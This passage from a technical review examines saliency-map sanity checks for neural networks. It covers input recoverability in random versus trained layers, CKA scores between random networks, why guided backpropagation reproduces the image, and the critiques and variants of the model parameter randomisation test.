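Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, directly measured how well layers preserve their input, with both trained and random weights. They used nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they took the small patch of input activations that its filters cover at one position, computed the layer's output there, and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from that output. They fitted the decoder on patches from 40,000 images and tested it on patches from 8,000 others. Their score, R², is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers.

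They then replaced the layer's weights with a default random draw, refitted its batch normalisation, and trained a new decoder on the same patches. Because the patches always came from the trained network, the experiment tests one random layer at a time on trained activations, as in independent-layer randomisation, rather than a wholly random network.

In seven of the nine networks, the R² of trained layers with filters larger than 1 × 1 fell from about 1.0 at the first such layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. In MobileNetV2 it fell only from 0.99 to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79. Random layers gave similar values. Spiridonov and colleagues mainly report the difference between the trained and the random R², averaged over layers, which is in the second column of the table. The third column gives the root mean square of the differences, so positive and negative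 differences don't cancel.

| Network | Trained minus random | Root mean square | Trained directions | Trained strengths | Trained sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | −0.029 | 0.047 | +0.029 | −0.025 | −0.068 |
| ResNet18 | +0.006 | 0.055 | +0.045 | −0.011 | −0.030 |
| ResNet50 | −0.003 | 0.035 | +0.035 | −0.021 | −0.022 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.043 | 0.102 | +0.019 | −0.017 | −0.044 |
| MobileNetV2 | −0.002 | 0.034 | +0.006 | −0.001 | −0.009 |
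| SqueezeNet 1.1 | −0.006 | 0.141 | +0.024 | −0.017 | −0.027 |
| AlexNet | −0.103 | 0.114 | −0.021 | −0.020 | −0.089 |
| DenseNet121 | −0.010 | 0.060 | +0.035 | −0.010 | −0.037 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.025 | 0.057 | −0.007 | −0.001 | −0.008 |

In eight of the nine networks, the random layers preserved slightly more on average than the trained ones. This makes sense, because classification doesn't require keeping everything about a picture. But several of the average differences are close to zero only because large differences between layers cancel. In SqueezeNet, the trained layers that reduce the number of channels preserved 0.167 more than their random counterparts, while those with larger filters preserved 0.130 less. Four of the nine average differences are also smaller than about 0.01, which Spiridonov and colleagues consider too small to separate from the effect of the choice of decoder.

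The last three columns show the change in R², relative to an ordinary random layer, after copying a single property of the trained weights into a random layer. Copying the directions that the trained filters respond to (the singular vectors of the weight matrix) usually raised R². Copying how strongly the layer responds to each direction (the singular values) lowered it, as did shifting the biases so that each neuron was active as often as in the trained layer. Copying the scale and shift of batch normalisation also lowered R² in most networks that use batch normalisation.

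These changes partly offset one another. In ResNet50 they were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the trained and random layers differed by only 0.003. A random layer can therefore preserve as much of its input as a trained one but preserve different parts. No single property explained the differences in every network.

The amount of compression predicted R² better than training did. Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression as the number of directions that account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. When this ratio was below 1, R² was close to 1 at any depth. Higher ratios generally went with lower R², with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.91 across networks. Four layers of ResNet50 illustrate this well because each takes patches of 1,152 numbers and outputs 128.

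| Layer in the second stage | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Block 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Block 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Block 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

A comparison of two training sets also suggests that the input matters. In the last layer of VGG16, R² was 0.98 when the network had been trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.75 when it had been trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Averaged over all layers, R² differed between the two versions by 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones. Since the tested layer's weights hardly affected this difference, it must come mostly from the activations that reach the layer.

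The whole layer can keep the information even when R² at one position is low. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 1 uses most activations nine times. If it has 128 channels in and 128 out, it outputs as many numbers as it receives, although the output at each position is computed from a patch nine times its size. A stronger decoder could also recover more from the same output.

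R² also gives most weight to the directions in which the patches vary most. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore calculated mutual information, which also counts directions with little variation, for a simplified model of four ResNet18 layers. In three of the four layers, the trained filters carried less mutual information than random filters at every noise level (206 bits against 261 in one case). But in two of those three, the trained filters had the higher R² when there was little noise, so whether trained or random filters preserve more can depend on the measure.

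### Why similarity scores rate random networks as alike

If random layers preserve the similarities between inputs, two random networks should score as similar on any measure based on those similarities. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular measure of this kind. For a set of n images, it uses one n × n table per network, showing how similar the network's activations are for each pair of images. CKA measures how well the two tables agree, with a maximum score of 1.

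*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) computed CKA at the first layer of two pairs of ResNets, using 20 images from CIFAR-10. CKA was 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and a copy of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and 0.99 between two random networks.

Cui and colleagues attribute the agreement between the two tables to the shared input, because images with similar pixels also tend to be similar in the early layers of any network. To correct for this, they built a third table from the pixels and subtracted the best-fitting multiple of it from each network's table. The score then dropped to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained networks now scored as more alike.

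Each "random" network was the trained network with noise of standard deviation 1 added to every weight. Trained weights are usually much smaller than 1, so little of what the network had learned probably survived, but the new weights were not drawn completely afresh.

The angle formula gives another reason why random networks look alike. In a wide ReLU network, the angle between two images after any number of layers depends only on their angle at the input, not on the random weights drawn. Two independent draws therefore produce nearly the same table of similarities, even though their individual neurons and class scores are unrelated. Subtracting a multiple of the pixel table can't remove all of this agreement because the formula isn't linear, which may partly explain why the random pair still scored 0.43 after the correction.

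Cui and colleagues also tested how deep into the network the scores distinguished trained pairs from random ones. They compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks either by adding stronger noise or by shuffling the trained weights within each layer.

| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled |
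|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction helped up to the fourth block, but from the fifth block on, almost no trained pair stood out from the random ones. The trained networks had learned different tasks, so their later layers may really differ, while the random networks still transform the same similarities in much the same way. A high CKA between a trained and a random network is therefore weak evidence that the random network has kept any of the trained one's function, and it does not measure whether the two networks give high scores to the same classes.

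## Why saliency maps of a random network still show the image

A random network's activations carry a lot of information about the image, but this information doesn't always reach the saliency map. For the same random network and photograph of a cat, the plain gradient can look like noise while guided backpropagation shows a recognisable cat. The difference comes from how each method uses the input and passes the signal back through the layers.

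### Multiplying by the input

To isolate the effect of the input, Adebayo and colleagues left out the network. They kept an image x fixed, drew two random vectors, u and v, to stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks, and multiplied the image by each vector, pixel by pixel. They tried truncated normal and uniform draws, and concluded that the structure of the input dominates the product, especially when most of the input is zero.

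Both products keep a digit's outline because its black background stays at zero, but the effect doesn't require a blank background. If the random numbers have the same distribution at every pixel, the expected absolute score of pixel i is |x_i| times a constant, so a heatmap of absolute scores is a noisy copy of the picture's brightness. With normal draws, the standard deviation of each absolute score is about 76% of its mean. Averaging over a 3 × 3 patch of equal brightness, as a viewer roughly does by eye, reduces this to 25%. An object of brightness 0.8 on a background of 0.2 remains easy to see because its mean absolute score is four times that of the background.

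The effect also appears in Adebayo and colleagues' linear model. When the weights w are random, the model's gradient is white noise. Integrated gradients gives (x − b) ⊙ w, where ⊙ multiplies element by element, and with a black baseline b this is the same product as in the experiment. (Their derivation has an extra factor of ½, which would violate completeness but doesn't change how the map looks.) Both methods use the same gradient, but only integrated gradients shows the image.

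### Edges from a single random convolution

Convolution can put the image's edges into the plain gradient without any multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σ_ij ReLU((w ∗ x)_ij).

Let a_ij be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. Each pixel away from the border affects nine filter outputs, and each of these contributes its weight to the gradient only if its ReLU is active. The gradient is therefore

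∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_m a_{i+k, j+m} w_km, with k and m running from −1 to 1.

In this formula, the image affects the gradient only through the pattern of active ReLUs around each pixel, so two pixels with the same pattern get the same score even if their values differ.

A single row of pixels is enough to show what happens at an edge. Suppose the filter's output at each pixel is −0.7 times the right neighbour, plus 0.5 times the pixel itself, plus 0.3 times the left neighbour. The pixel values in the row below step from 0.2 to 0.8 and continue unchanged on both sides.

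| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filter output | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ReLU active | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pixel 6 affects the outputs at pixels 5, 6 and 7, with weights of −0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The ReLU at pixel 5 is off, so the gradient at pixel 6 is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. In the flat areas, dark or bright, all three ReLUs are on, so the gradient is −0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.1. Only the step stands out in the saliency map, even though nobody trained the filter to find edges.

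Many random filters would miss this edge. If all three weights are positive, every ReLU stays active and the gradient is the same everywhere. With independent normal weights, the pattern of active ReLUs changes at this step in about 25% of draws, but in only about 4% at a fainter step from 0.5 to 0.6. Of 64 random filters, we would expect about 16 to mark the strong edge and two or three to mark the faint one.

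The edge is clean partly because the network adds up all the filter outputs with equal weight. A random fully connected layer would give neighbouring outputs unrelated positive and negative weights, which would make the flat areas noisy. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that the plain gradient of such a network approaches Gaussian noise as the number of filters grows. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" a similar principle applies to stacked convolutions. Convolution alone therefore only weakly explains why the map of a deep random network shows a recognisable picture.

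### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie and colleagues prove that when the same network has many random filters and a random output layer, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the experimenter chooses.

Suppose a filter w is applied to one patch y of the image, and an output weight V connects the filter's response at this patch to the class score. The filter is active when w·y > 0, that is, when w is less than 90° from y. In the average of many active filters, the components at right angles to y cancel out, leaving a vector in the direction of y.

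The plain gradient adds V times w for each active filter. Because V is negative as often as it is positive, these contributions average to zero and leave only noise. Guided backpropagation discards the contributions with a negative V, so the average doesn't cancel. If all the weights have standard deviation c, the average contribution per filter is

(c²/2π) · y/‖y‖,

a small copy of the patch. Putting the copies back in their places gives an approximate picture of the whole image. It isn't exact, because dividing by ‖y‖ makes dark patches as strong as bright ones.

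The number of filters needed for a clear picture depends on the size of the patch. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most around a thousand are needed to bring the error below 0.1. A neuron in a fully connected layer takes the whole image as input, so the same averaging would need far more neurons.

They confirmed this on a photograph of a tabby cat. With 256 random convolutional filters of 7 × 7 pixels, guided backpropagation reproduced the cat, while the plain gradient produced noise. With a fully connected hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, both methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a smaller image, a fully connected network produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Depth made little difference, since guided backpropagation on a random VGG-16 still reproduced every fine detail of the photograph.

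On the trained VGG-16, only parts of the photograph came through. Nie and colleagues explain that trained filters respond to a narrow range of patterns, such as edges, so a patch without any of them activates few filters and drops out of the map. To find out which layers did this, they ran what amount to both randomisation procedures:

- When they kept the trained weights up to a given layer and left the later ones random, the map lost more of the background with each additional trained convolutional layer up to the first in the fifth block. Training the layers above that one made almost no difference.
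- When they randomised a single layer, the map became blurry if it was the first convolution. It was sharp but full of background if it was the first convolution of the third block, and practically normal if it was the first of the fifth.

The evidence is a handful of pictures, but they agree that the lower convolutional layers affect the map and the upper layers hardly do.

### Rules that pass back only positive relevance

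The z⁺ rule of LRP also discards negative contributions. The convergence that Sixt and colleagues demonstrated explains why randomising the upper layers barely changes the rule's maps, because the lower layers determine the direction on which the maps converge. It doesn't fully explain any similarity that remains once the lower layers have been randomised too.

The rest of the explanation probably lies in the activations that the rule uses. A neuron i with inputs h_j passes to input j the share

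[w_ij h_j]⁺ / Σ_k [w_ik h_k]⁺,

where [ ]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. In the first layer, the inputs h_j are the pixels. If the pixel values are positive and the patch is large enough, random weights give each pixel an average share roughly proportional to its brightness. All the shares are positive, so averaging over many neurons preserves this pattern instead of cancelling it. The shares from one neuron add up to 1, which means that a pixel's brightness matters mainly in comparison with its neighbours. Some versions of LRP use a different rule for the first layer, and this last step wouldn't apply to them.

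Sixt and colleagues ran the cascade on VGG-16 with 200 ImageNet photographs. For the methods that converge, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even with some of the convolutional layers randomised. Convergence doesn't require a deep network. In a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, two random relevance vectors ended up with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 under the z⁺ rule. Convergence across the image is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones because each filter mixes relevance only within its own window.

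The exceptions support the explanation. DeepLIFT didn't converge, but a version that kept positive and negative relevance apart did. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated methods because only one part of the rule changed. LRP-αβ, which weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, still converged with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but produced noisier maps, and it still converged considerably on ResNet-50.

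*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that the earlier theories describe known behaviour without predicting anything new. It proposes that these maps represent the input information a network uses, rather than scoring each input. On that view, the map of a random VGG-16 would show the whole photograph because the network has no trained filters to screen anything out. This fits the results of Nie and colleagues, but it also means the map doesn't show how much each pixel mattered, which is what people usually use it to find out.

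### The image in the trained network's map

A trained network's map and a random network's map get a high similarity score only if the image shows up in both. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the image affects the maps of trained networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to identify the class. In the second version, half of each class had the watermark, and in the third version, no photographs had it.

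The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their score for separating the classes (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The saliency maps barely reflected this. For all five methods tested, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the image's average absolute score when a watermark was present and about the average when it wasn't. Whether a watermark was present explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, and whether it had been informative or merely common during training explained 2% to 3%.

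Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness scale, so that black was 1 and white was 0. The pictures stayed the same, but the bright watermark now had low pixel values. With ε-LRP and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, a watermark now lowered the area's score instead of raising it, as we would expect if these methods multiply by the input. The same happened with integrated gradients on two of the three versions of the data. LRP-αβ and deconvolution still gave the watermark a high score, much as an edge detector would. Deconvolution, like guided backpropagation, drops negative values on the backward pass.

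Training made some difference, because networks that had never seen a watermark gave it clearly higher scores than the other networks did. Taking absolute values also hides any change in sign. Still, the image can dominate the maps of both trained and random networks through its pixel values and its edges, so the two maps can look alike even if the networks have nothing in common.

### What full randomisation says about the confounding charge

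Binder and colleagues' objection about retained function doesn't apply when every layer is randomised. Any similarity that then persists across many images and random draws of the weights must come from the method, the architecture or the input.

These three can't always be separated, as the pictures from Nie and colleagues' small random networks show.

| Random network | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
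|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Noise | Recognisable image |
| Fully connected | Noise | Noise |

The cat appeared only when convolution and the backward rule were used together. Both cells of the top row use the same network and photograph, so the method is at least partly responsible for the cat. This comparison doesn't depend on any trained layer.

The 2018 verdict on guided backpropagation still holds, but more narrowly. An erratum in the code repository *sanity checks saliency* withdraws the claim that the method is completely invariant to the weights. It says that randomising the lower layers distorts the map, while randomising the upper layers still has no effect. It also says that the map of a fully random network closely resembles the input, as Nie and colleagues predict. The test compares the random network's map with the trained network's map, so resemblance to the input is not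 quite what the test measures.

Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the weights of the lower convolutional layers, which affect what parts of the image come through. It hardly depends on the upper layers, which distinguish between classes. Nie and colleagues tested this by comparing the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. In both a trained and a random VGG-16, the maps differed far less with guided backpropagation than with the plain gradient. A method with this fault can't explain why a network predicted one class rather than another, although it may show which details the lower layers pass on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of saliency methods, still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a modified backward rule that fails the test.

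Adebayo and colleagues tested only one variant of LRP, ε-LRP, in an additional cascade on MNIST, so the verdict doesn't extend to LRP as a whole. On ReLU networks, ε-LRP is practically the same as gradient × input, so a digit's outline in its map is weak evidence of whether it responds to the weights. The z⁺ rule does share guided backpropagation's main fault, but the evidence for this comes from Sixt and colleagues. Variants that mix several rules have to be tested separately.

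### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld object that the choice of task can make two maps agree even at full randomisation. They draw a causal graph with four variables: the task T, the image X, the model M and the saliency map S. The task affects both the model and the image, and these in turn affect the map. There is thus a second route from the model to the map, M ← T → X → S, which runs backwards through the task. To remove its influence, they propose averaging the difference between the trained and the random map over several tasks:

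Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · P(T = t | X = x).

Here M_t is a model trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The original test corresponds to using only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

"Confounding" is arguably the wrong word for this. The second route passes through the image, and the test blocks that route by using the same image for both maps. The experimenter also chooses the network's weights. The argument still shows that a result from one task may not hold for another, even with the same image and method.

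Yona and Greenfeld designed three tasks to show this:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the lower half of every second MNIST digit on average and trained a network to detect the deletion. For complete digits, the guided backpropagation maps of this network and a random one were clearly different, whereas on the ordinary digit task they are almost the same.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to identify.
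- **Pairs of photographs.** They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name the one from a particular group of five classes. It reached an accuracy of about 77%. Its maps marked only the relevant picture, while a random ResNet-18 and the pretrained one without fine-tuning marked both.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed equally well. The evidence is again example maps without similarity scores, but the differences are large, and the tasks with two objects have a known correct answer, which is rare in this field.

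The random network's map still shows the image in these experiments, and in the last task it shows both photographs. The scores would fall because the trained network now needs only part of the image, so its map no longer covers everything the random network's map does.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to training, but they don't show that it responds to the upper layers. Networks trained on different tasks can have different convolutional filters, and those filters alone might suppress the irrelevant object. A clearer experiment would retrain only the layers above the convolutional ones on the second task and check whether the map still changes.

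Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a saliency method that ignores the model. They worry that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both methods they tried pass once the task is suitable. They would rather compare methods on one task at a time, using partly artificial images for which the right answer is known.

### Images, text and the multiplier

Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much multiplying by the input contributes. They ran the cascade on an Inception network, using both the usual integrated gradients and a version without the factor (x_i − b_i), which leaves only the averaged gradient. They repeated each step with ten random draws.

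Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third step on, and their SSIM with the original was about half what it was with the multiplier. The signed rank correlation dropped to about zero for both versions when the last layer was randomised, and stayed there. Part of the gap in SSIM may come from dark areas, where the multiplier pushes both the original and randomised maps towards zero, and matching blank regions get a high SSIM.

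They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. The maps became dissimilar with or without the multiplier, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero. BERT represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, and the experimenters added up the scores over the list to get one score per fragment. If the gradient is random, positive and negative terms largely cancel in this sum. The sum's typical size depends on the length of the vector e − b, the difference between the fragment's representation and the baseline. If these lengths are similar for all fragments, multiplying by e − b does not make the input visible in the scores the way multiplying by brightness does for a photograph.

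Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. However, they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The median rank correlation was close to zero in both cases, although it varied more for text. The difference they found therefore comes mostly from the visible structure in photographs, which lists of word scores lack.

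The results of the randomisation tests depend on the network as well as the kind of input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to networks that locate objects in pictures, and singled out EfficientDet-D0 as giving high-quality explanations that pass.

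## Choosing the order, the baseline and the controls

Full randomisation avoids the objection about retained function, but it doesn't show which layers have little effect on a saliency map. An experimenter who compared only the trained and fully random networks could miss that guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the upper layers, because the maps still change when the lower layers are randomised.

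| Comparison network | What it removes | What it leaves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down cascade | Learned weights, from the output down | Trained lower layers, until the last step | Does the map respond to the upper layers? |
| Independent layers | One layer's learned weights | Every other trained layer and any skip connection | Does the map respond to this layer? |
| Bottom-up cascade | Learned weights, from the input up | Trained upper layers that receive random features | Does the map respond to the lower layers? |
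| Full randomisation only | All learned weights | The architecture, the image and the method | Does the map respond to the learned weights at all? |
| Shuffled trained weights | The arrangement of the weights | Their values, and so their average and spread | Does the arrangement matter, or only the size? |
| Training on random labels | The link between images and labels | A trained network that has memorised its images | Does the map depend on what the true labels taught? |

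### Randomising from the bottom up

Hedström and colleagues prefer the bottom-up cascade or full randomisation, and they credit the bottom-up order to Binder and colleagues. But Binder and colleagues said only that this order "could" behave differently, because it removes the strong activations their theorem relies on.

The supplement to the 2024 paper compares top-down and bottom-up randomisation on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs. In both orders, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, which is chance, as soon as one layer was randomised. SSIM with the original map fell faster in the bottom-up order, and the methods' scores were closer together. The z⁺ rule and guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by the top-down cascade, looked more sensitive to the weights in the bottom-up one.

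Accuracy alone is not enough to measure the output, because it can't show that the trained layers still determine which parts of the image affect the output. After the first top-down step, accuracy is already at chance, even though only the classifier is random and every feature below it is intact.

Hedström and colleagues also computed ε-LRP maps for the output of an intermediate layer and for the output of the whole network. Randomising the first layer changed both maps. Randomising the last layer changed only the map for the whole network, and changed it less than randomising the first layer did. The map for the intermediate layer could not have changed when the last layer was randomised, because an intermediate layer's output doesn't depend on the layers above it.

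A bottom-up cascade can miss a method's insensitivity to the upper layers, just as a top-down cascade can miss insensitivity to the lower ones. If a method depends on the lower layers and ignores the upper ones, its map changes at the first steps, and the similarity to the original map can stay low for the rest of the cascade. We would therefore expect guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule to do better in this order because of their known insensitivity to the upper layers. Their better results don't show that the top-down cascade misjudged them.

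The experimenter can recover some of the missing information by comparing each map with the map from the previous step as well as with the original. Suppose layers 1 to 10 are already random. If randomising layer 11 substantially changes the network's output but not the map, the method is probably insensitive to layer 11.

Both cascades end with a fully random network, so their similarity scores should agree at the last step, apart from differences between random draws. Any advantage of the bottom-up order must come from the steps in between. In the supplement, the order of randomisation only slightly affected how the methods ranked. Hedström and colleagues suggest that SSIM's sensitivity to noise may be one reason, and ask for more experiments on the bottom-up order.

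Adebayo and colleagues had already run a "reverse cascading randomization" in 2018, but they show it only in one panel of the last appendix figure and don't discuss it in the text, so it helps little in comparing the two orders. The bug that Sixt and colleagues confirmed affected the early layers, which a reverse cascade randomises first. If the same code produced the panel, its guided backpropagation maps are unreliable from the first randomisation step.

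### Shuffled weights and random labels

Freshly drawn weights can be much larger or smaller than the trained ones, and a map might change for that reason alone. Shuffling the trained weights within a layer controls for this because it keeps their values. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* used this version of the test.

The shuffled layer keeps some properties it acquired in training. Suppose a neuron has weights (−0.9, −0.8, 0.1) and three inputs of 1. The weighted sum is −1.6 in any order, so the ReLU always gives 0. With fresh weights drawn from a distribution centred on zero, the neuron would be active in half of all draws. Shuffling is therefore a useful addition to a fresh draw. Copying single properties of the trained weights into a random layer, as Spiridonov and colleagues did, gives finer control.

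Adebayo and colleagues ran a separate test, the data randomisation test, in which they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

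They ran this test on the small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The gradient × input and integrated gradients maps changed mainly in the signs of their scores, and the digit stayed visible. The guided backpropagation map changed too, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

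A network trained on random labels is a more realistic comparison than one with random weights, since training has shaped all its layers. But its maps are harder to interpret. The network has to use the digit's pixels to memorise its label, so a faithful map could highlight the digit both for this network and for one trained on the true labels. If the two maps differ, the labels may not be the reason, because two networks trained on the true labels from different starting weights may also give different maps. The experimenter should train such a pair and measure how much their maps differ. Only a larger difference between the random-label and true-label maps can be put down to the labels.

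### Why noise gets the best score

None of these comparison networks makes the similarity score suitable for ranking methods. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM. They treat the values of two maps in the same window as random variables with fixed means and a covariance that isn't negative. The expected absolute SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this lowest value is at most

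C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

For maps scaled to a range of 1, a common choice is C₂ = 0.0009. If both maps have a variance of 0.05 within the window, the limit is about 0.009, so pure noise gets a nearly perfect score.

Adding noise to a reasonable method improves its score too. If we add independent noise with k times the variance of the original values to both maps, the covariance stays the same, but each variance becomes 1 + k times as large. This divides the SSIM by 1 + k, if we ignore the small constants. With k = 3, a similarity of 0.6 drops to 0.15, although the noise has only made the maps harder to read. Rescaling the maps doesn't restore the similarity, because it changes the covariance and the variances together.

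Gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy, and Binder and colleagues regard this noise as one reason gradient methods do so well on the test.

### Averaging the noise away

*Sanity Checks Revisited*, a 2023 workshop paper by Hedström, Weber and colleagues, proposed two modified versions of the original test, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). The 2024 paper develops both versions.

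Smooth MPRT removes noise before comparing the maps. The experimenter makes N copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages their saliency maps. The experimenter does the same with the randomised network and then computes the similarity of the two averages:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σ e_i , (1/N) Σ ê_i ),

where e_i and ê_i are the trained and the randomised network's maps for the i-th copy, and ρ is the similarity score.

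Averaging can reveal a similarity that noise had hidden. Suppose two maps share a pattern with a variance of 1, and each has independent noise with a variance of 9. Their correlation is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If the noise is also independent between copies of a map, averaging 50 copies of each map reduces the noise variance to 0.18, and the correlation rises to 1/1.18 = 0.85. In practice the noise in a gradient map is partly the same for neighbouring inputs, so averaging removes less of it.

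Hedström and colleagues tested 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies and recommend 50, because the results changed little beyond that. They set the noise level as in SmoothGrad, which usually uses a standard deviation of 20% of the input's range. The formula in their supplement divides 0.2 by the range instead of multiplying, so anyone repeating the test should check the code.

They ran the test from the bottom up on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with seven saliency methods. Averaging raised the SSIM of the gradient-based methods considerably but barely affected the z⁺ rule or guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

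These results support the claim that noise had improved the gradient methods' scores. But most of the gap remained, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of it. The smoothed test also evaluates a map that a user of the plain gradient never sees. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness may be a genuine property of a method and that removing it could bias the result.

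### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and calculates the relative rise after full randomisation:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e).

Here, e is the trained network's map, ê is the fully random network's map, and ξ is the entropy of a map's histogram. The experimenter sorts the map's scores into B bins and computes ξ = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of scores in bin i. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. A positive q means that the random network's map is more complex than the trained network's, which they count in the method's favour.

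A map with eight pixels and a histogram with four bins is enough to show the calculation.

| Network | Pixels in each bin | Entropy | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.074 | |
| Random, scores spread evenly | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.386 | 0.29 |
| Random, same counts but different pixels | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.074 | 0 |

In the last row, q is 0 even though the random network may give its highest score to a completely different pixel. The test would miss this change because the histogram doesn't record where the scores are. Reversing the sign of every score also leaves the entropy unchanged, since it only mirrors the histogram.

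The test needs only two maps per image and avoids the problem of partly trained networks. Its rankings also differed greatly from those of the original test. Hedström and colleagues compared ten saliency methods and a control that returned random scores. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result, but no method was best on every network and dataset.

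Hedström and colleagues checked the tests by making small and large changes to the images or the network's weights. A reliable test should give similar scores and the same ranking of methods after a small change, and different scores and rankings after a large one. They combined these criteria into a reliability score with a maximum of 1. The table shows averages calculated from their results, with eight combinations of network and saliency methods in each row.

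| Images | Original MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 0.600 | 0.614 | 0.668 |
| ImageNet | 0.623 | 0.635 | 0.625 |

Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT were each more reliable than the original test in 12 of the 16 combinations. But the gains from Smooth MPRT are small, Efficient MPRT has almost no advantage on ImageNet, and many of the differences are within one standard deviation. Hedström and colleagues used only fully random networks in all three tests, so the results don't show which layer order is better. The reliability scores measure consistency, so they also don't show whether a test ranks the more faithful methods higher.

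### Should a random network give a more complex map?

Efficient MPRT assumes that a faithful map should have a higher entropy when the network is fully randomised. Hedström and colleagues reason that a fully random network is less certain about the class, so a faithful map of it should contain less information. But the entropy of the class probabilities and the entropy of a map's histogram can each rise without the other.

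Guided backpropagation is the clearest problem, because its map shows more of the photograph for a random VGG-16 than for a trained one. A photograph usually contains a wide range of values, so the histogram's entropy could easily rise after randomisation. Efficient MPRT would then give the method a higher score for reproducing its input. This may be why guided backpropagation scored so well, although Hedström and colleagues didn't test this.

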